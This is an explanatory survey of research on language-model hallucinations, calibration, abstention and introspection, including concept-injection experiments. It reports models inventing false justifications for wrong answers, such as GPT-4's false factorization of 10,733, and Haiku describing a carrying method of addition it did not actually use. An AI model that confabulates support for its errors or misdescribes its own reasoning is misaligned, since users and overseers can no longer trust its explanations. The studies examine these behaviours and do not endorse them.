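Greedy decoding removes chance, but small changes to the prompt can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied such cases in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question after three worked examples and collected six answers, one with greedy decoding and five sampled at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known to the model if all six answers were right, and as unknown if none was.

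They then asked the known questions again after a different introduction. The table gives the share of these questions that the models now answered wrongly, as a range across models.

| Introduction | Trivia questions | Web search questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in a persona's voice | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story about students who need only a pass mark, with typos | 4–6% | 9–14% |
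| Three questions with wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The instruction may not have caused the switch, because this prompt also had one worked example instead of three. The model may also have been unreliable on some of the known facts. If the right answer is the model's most likely one and has a probability of 0.8, all six answers will still be right about a third of the time.

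A linear classifier using the hidden states at the end of the answer could partly distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. On trivia, it was about 50 percent accurate after the milder introductions and 60 to 70 percent accurate after the wrong examples, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors despite knowledge, but at most 3.2 percent of the errors from ignorance. Part of this difference arises because errors despite knowledge are by definition sensitive to the prompt.

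Models are also highly certain of many of these wrong answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold for high certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above this threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used more natural prompts and found 9 to 43 percent, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

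To check whether the high-certainty errors were noise, the 2025 study compared those that occurred under two different introductions. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, 27 percent of the questions with such an error under either introduction had one under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the figure was 4 percent. High-certainty errors are therefore not random, but they need not be a separate kind of error, because the same overlap would appear if certainty varied smoothly from question to question and stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed.

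Bad luck in sampling cannot explain many high-certainty errors. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, sampling again will give the right answer at most 10% of the time.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

A wrong token can lead to more errors in the same answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, before showing any reasoning. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer cannot solve hard cases of the prime and flight problems in a single step, so the first word was often a guess.

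ChatGPT was right 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 17 percent. When they were wrong, they then justified the answer with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, answered that 10,733 was not prime and gave the false factorization 3 × 3,577. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false claims when they were presented alone, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent.

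These figures may overstate what the models recognised, because a model that tends to answer "No" would also reject many false claims. Every question of a given type also had the same correct answer, so a bias in the first word could explain much of the low accuracy. Still, the divisibility example shows that a model can write a claim in one context and reject it in another.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the initial mistakes did not come from random sampling. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar error rates. Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. A model that has learned to continue text consistently will justify a wrong "No" in the same way as a right one, so the false justifications do not require a special mechanism for falsehood.

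### Reasoning against strong associations

Models can also have learned every fact they need and still combine the facts wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute such errors to associations that are more common in the training text than the ones the question requires. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

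In their theory, the prompt activates a shortcut *s* and a correct line of inference *r*, and

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (π*ₛ* / π*ᵣ*) × (*c*ₛ / *c*ᵣ)

Here π is how often the training text contains each association, and *c* is how strongly each line of inference favours its own answer. If short distances go with walking 20 times as often as car washes go with driving, and *c* is equal for both, the model is about 20 times as likely to say "walk" as "drive". The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a model that gave more weight to "car wash" in this context would avoid the error.

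Hu and colleagues tested the idea on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists and ends with a fact that rules one out, such as that the person did not formulate special relativity. Two separate questions check whether the model knows the deciding facts. The table gives error rates for some of the models, all of which now have successors.

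| Model and setting | All questions | Both facts known | At least one fact not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% |

Across all models and settings, 36 to 80 percent of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. These shares are high partly because the models usually answered both questions correctly. Missing knowledge still made errors more likely in every setting, and much more likely in most. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to between 0 and 3.4 percent.

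The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. All the models erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for familiar names should have made them err more. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a specific attribute, such as an award. They did not measure how often such links occur in training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

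They also tested detectors on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions where the model had learned both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an AUROC of 0.67. The model's errors on these questions, like associated hallucinations, are hard to distinguish from correct answers.

### Which errors are due to chance

A wrong answer is due to chance if the model would often answer the same prompt correctly. Such errors seem to be uncommon on short factual questions. In *HACK*, only 3 to 5 percent of questions received both right and wrong answers in six attempts. Even if five of the six answers to each of these questions were wrong, these questions would account for less than a tenth of all wrong answers. A temperature above the 0.5 used for most attempts would produce more mixed results, but in Gekhman and colleagues' study, even 1,000 samples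 often contained no right answer.

Close calls between right and wrong answers appear to play a larger role when measured by probabilities instead of sampled answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16 to 47 percent of hallucinations occurred when the right answer already had a substantial probability, and the share rose with model size. Some of these errors can occur even without random sampling. For example, if "Chicago" has a probability of 0.4 and two ways of beginning the correct answer, "Honolulu", have 0.3 each, greedy decoding always picks "Chicago", although "Honolulu" is more probable overall.

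The one-process view is right about errors due to chance. A random draw alone determined whether the model wrote "Yangon" or "Naypyidaw", so no detector could have predicted the answer beforehand.

Chance cannot explain an error under greedy decoding. Llama used the same weights to answer "polar bear" after one prompt and "Arctic fox" after another, so the difference must come from the hidden states the prompts produced. This supports the *different states* reading, but a state that leads to a wrong answer doesn't necessarily contain any sign that the answer is wrong.

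## Whether models can report what they know

A probe can sometimes detect from a model's hidden states that an answer is probably wrong. The model may still be unable to warn its user, because the layers that produce the reply may not use the same information. A model that reliably warned users about its errors would have to be using some internal difference between right and wrong answers. Defenders of the one-process view doubt that such a difference exists.

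### Three abilities and their tests

The claim that a model "knows when it doesn't know" can mean that its stated confidence tracks its accuracy, that it declines questions it would get wrong, or that it has *privileged access* to its own state. Privileged access means having information about itself that an outsider with the same text lacks.

| Ability | Test | How a model could pass without access to its own state |
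|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence tracks accuracy | Ask for a percentage with each answer and compute the AUROC and the calibration error | By learning which kinds of question are hard |
| Declines when ignorant | Check whether accuracy on attempted questions is higher than if the model had declined at random | By declining whenever a name is unfamiliar |
| Privileged access | Give another model the same text and training data and compare the two models' predictions | Only if the other model is less capable or less well trained |

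A model may predict its own errors from the question and what it has learned about its past performance. A teacher who has marked a pupil's earlier tests can often predict in the same way which questions the pupil will miss.

### Stated confidence and abstention

A model's stated confidence can be as informative as a probe. In the *LLM Microscope* tests, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence predicted whether its trivia answers were correct slightly better than its hidden states did. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) and P(IK) also tracked accuracy, although P(IK) needed extra training. But a chat model's confidence also depends on whether the conversation presents the answer as its own or the user's.

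Developers can train a model to state better confidence with a scoring rule. Suppose the penalty for stating confidence *c* is (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

This average penalty is smallest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, it is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.0. The rule rewards accurate confidence whatever its source, so a model that had learned only that its answers about obscure judges are usually wrong would also improve its score.

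The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025 suggest that models can abstain selectively. In these results, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 24 percent for the older o4-mini, which almost never abstained. If o4-mini had declined half of the questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would still have been about 24 percent. The two models got similar numbers of questions right overall, so greater knowledge alone probably does not explain the newer model's higher accuracy. It apparently declined mainly questions that it would have got wrong.

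However, models still give some wrong answers instead of abstaining, even when the question states a penalty for errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training worked poorly on associated hallucinations. A default refusal that depends on a name being unfamiliar, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, would not prevent them either.

### Predicting one's own correctness

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain private information about whether it will answer correctly. They gave each question to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's hidden states at the question's last token. They then trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly, using either the target's own hidden states or another model's. If the target's states contain private information, probes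 trained on them should predict its correctness better than probes trained on another model's states.

On the full test sets, another model's hidden states usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as the model's own hidden states did. This was true for two of the three target models on factual questions and for all three on mathematical ones. One reason is that any two models were usually both right or both wrong, on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so signs that Llama will fail also predict that Qwen will fail.

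The researchers next scored the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. On factual questions, the target's own probe now had an advantage of about 5 percent, which was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. On mathematics questions, the target's own probe still had no advantage.

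Selecting questions that exactly one model answers correctly puts the outsider at a disadvantage. On these questions, any sign that Llama will succeed is a sign that Qwen will fail, so a probe that learned to treat Llama's success as evidence of Qwen's will be misled. The gap may therefore exaggerate how much private information the target has. But Llama's hidden states can mislead the probe this way only if they contain information about Llama's own success. So the models do seem to have some private information about factual recall, although a probe extracted it and the models were not asked to report it.

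The advantage has not appeared when models make the predictions themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) tested five families of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of other models. Because fine-tuning might have hidden an advantage, the paper also compared models without it and found the same result.

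Predicting one's own behaviour is a different task, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data. The ability did not extend to tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

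Even if a model were clearly better than an outsider at predicting its own behaviour, that would show little about correctness. The model could work out its answer to the imagined question and report some feature of it, such as its second letter. An outsider might not be able to do this, but the model could do it equally well whether its answer was right or wrong ("Honolulu" or "Chicago").

### Labels computed from a model's own hidden states

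Some researchers have asked models to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined two such studies in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026). They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is *privileged access*, meaning that the model must not be able to do the task from the input alone. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as that one of them has changed.

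Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences about everyday conduct, some of which described ethical violations. They measured where each sentence's hidden state fell along a chosen direction and labelled the sentence high or low. They then showed models labelled examples and asked them to label new sentences. The models did well above chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their own states.

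Singh and colleagues tested whether the sentences alone could explain this. For a direction trained to detect ethical violations, a model could succeed just by judging whether the sentence describes one. They therefore shuffled the violation labels before training the direction, which removed its connection to meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Other labels came from the directions along which the hidden states varied most. A simple classifier predicted these at least as well as the models did, using only the token vectors that enter the first layer.

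The other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), examined conflicts between a stored fact and a false claim in the prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France". They used a measure based on the hidden states to sort the strength of each competing belief into three levels, and the model had to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the initial vectors for two names, here "France" and "Rome". The table gives the accuracies.

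| Strength to predict | Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact, Llama 3 70B | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| False claim, Llama 3 70B | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Stored fact, Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| False claim, Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier had an advantage, since it could learn from up to 450 examples while the models saw only 30. But it could predict these labels without access to the model's hidden states, so the models' success is not evidence of introspection.

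It is not evidence against introspection either, because a model that uses the input when a task allows it might still have access to some of its internal states. The failure with shuffled labels is also ambiguous, because an arbitrary direction may be very hard to learn from examples even for a model that can report more meaningful states.

### Detecting an injected concept

Changing the hidden states while leaving the text alone avoids this problem. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised such a test in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to "targeted digital neurosurgery". As Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes it, the procedure has four steps:

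1. Record the model's hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the vector to the hidden states at one layer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly.

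Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the commercially released Claude models that Lindsey tested raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. The vectors did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result.

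Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected the reply, but the model did not report it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traced how open models detect and name injected concepts. In Gemma 3 27B, "gate" features make the model deny by default that it detects an injection. Injecting a concept activates other features that suppress the gates, much as familiar names suppress Haiku's default refusal. The model detects the injection and names the concept in different layers.

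The ability to detect an injection appears only after post-training. Gemma's base version claimed to detect one about as often when there was none as when there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training. It could not distinguish the two cases after being trained to imitate good replies, but it could after later training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anything had been injected into the earlier context. But the logit lens showed clear signs of detection inside the model, and these signs weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work made the model report injections far more often.

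| Model and condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, concept also identified | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version | 40–42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | – |
| Qwen 32B, informative prompt | 39.9% | 0.6 points more than with the ordinary prompt |

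The detection rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different injections and scoring. But the differences within Gemma and Qwen show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

### Tampering or a strange prompt

Lindsey's test meets the privileged access condition because the text is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass by detecting that something is unusual, without representing that its hidden states have changed. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, but that would not be introspection.

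They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must keep talking about it, but the experimenters don't change the hidden states. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, both detected some injections and raised few false alarms, as Lindsey had found. But the models also often described gaslight trials as injections.

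The researchers then offered prompt manipulation as a third option. With one wording of the instructions, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The table shows Llama's answers with another wording.

| What the researchers did | Model says nothing happened | Model says injection | Model says prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
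| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama was somewhat sensitive to the difference, since it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when the prompt was strange. Its average accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. However, it attributed injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly, and the results varied widely between concepts.

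The choice of layer may have made the task harder. Llama did best when the researchers injected the concept at layer 2 of 80, where the hidden states are still close to the input. In Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outside researchers have no access to its hidden states.

They also acknowledge that a model could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from, so failing to identify the source does not rule out introspection. Their result does show that passing the original test is not enough to establish introspection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reached a similar view in December after repeating the injection experiments on many models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He notes that the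 most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine.

### From injected concepts to wrong answers

Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, it might not be able to recognise its own errors. An injected thought about bread does not fit the conversation, but the incorrect "Chicago" in "born in Chicago" comes from ordinary recall and fits its context well, so a model that reported every unusual state could still miss it.

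In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the hidden states before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently checked whether the word matched its earlier internal state. "Chicago" would pass this check, because the model was about to write it.

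A more relevant experiment would alter a correctness signal instead of an unrelated concept. If weakening the signal lowered the model's stated confidence without changing its answer, the model's report would depend on that signal. This test is worth trying because the injection experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on internal states that are not visible in the text.

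### Explanations that do not match the computation

A model can also give a correct answer but a false account of how it reached that answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

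The schoolbook method gives 95, so a reader checking the explanation would find no error. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations but learned a different method for doing it. Its account resembles confabulation in the ordinary sense, even though the answer is correct. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model computed the answer that way.

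Training can sometimes make a model's reports match its behavior more closely. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences about five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training examples showed only the choices, so the model was never trained to describe the preferences. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its own description of the preferences. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

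How accurately a model reports what it knows may depend on where it stores the information. A model with 14 billion parameters described its preferences more accurately when researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained all of them. They suggest that a model can report information only if it is available early enough for the layers that put it into words. In 32 pairs of models, the accurate reporters also used more similar components for choosing and reporting (a cosine similarity of 0.34) than the inaccurate ones did (0.08). But all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the trained model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions might contribute to this result.

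Early in training, then, the model acted on information it could not report accurately. The same could be true of a correctness signal that forms only in late layers. But the preferences were lasting facts stored in the weights, and the model could learn them over thousands of examples. To report whether a particular answer is right, a model would need access to a state that arises while it is answering.
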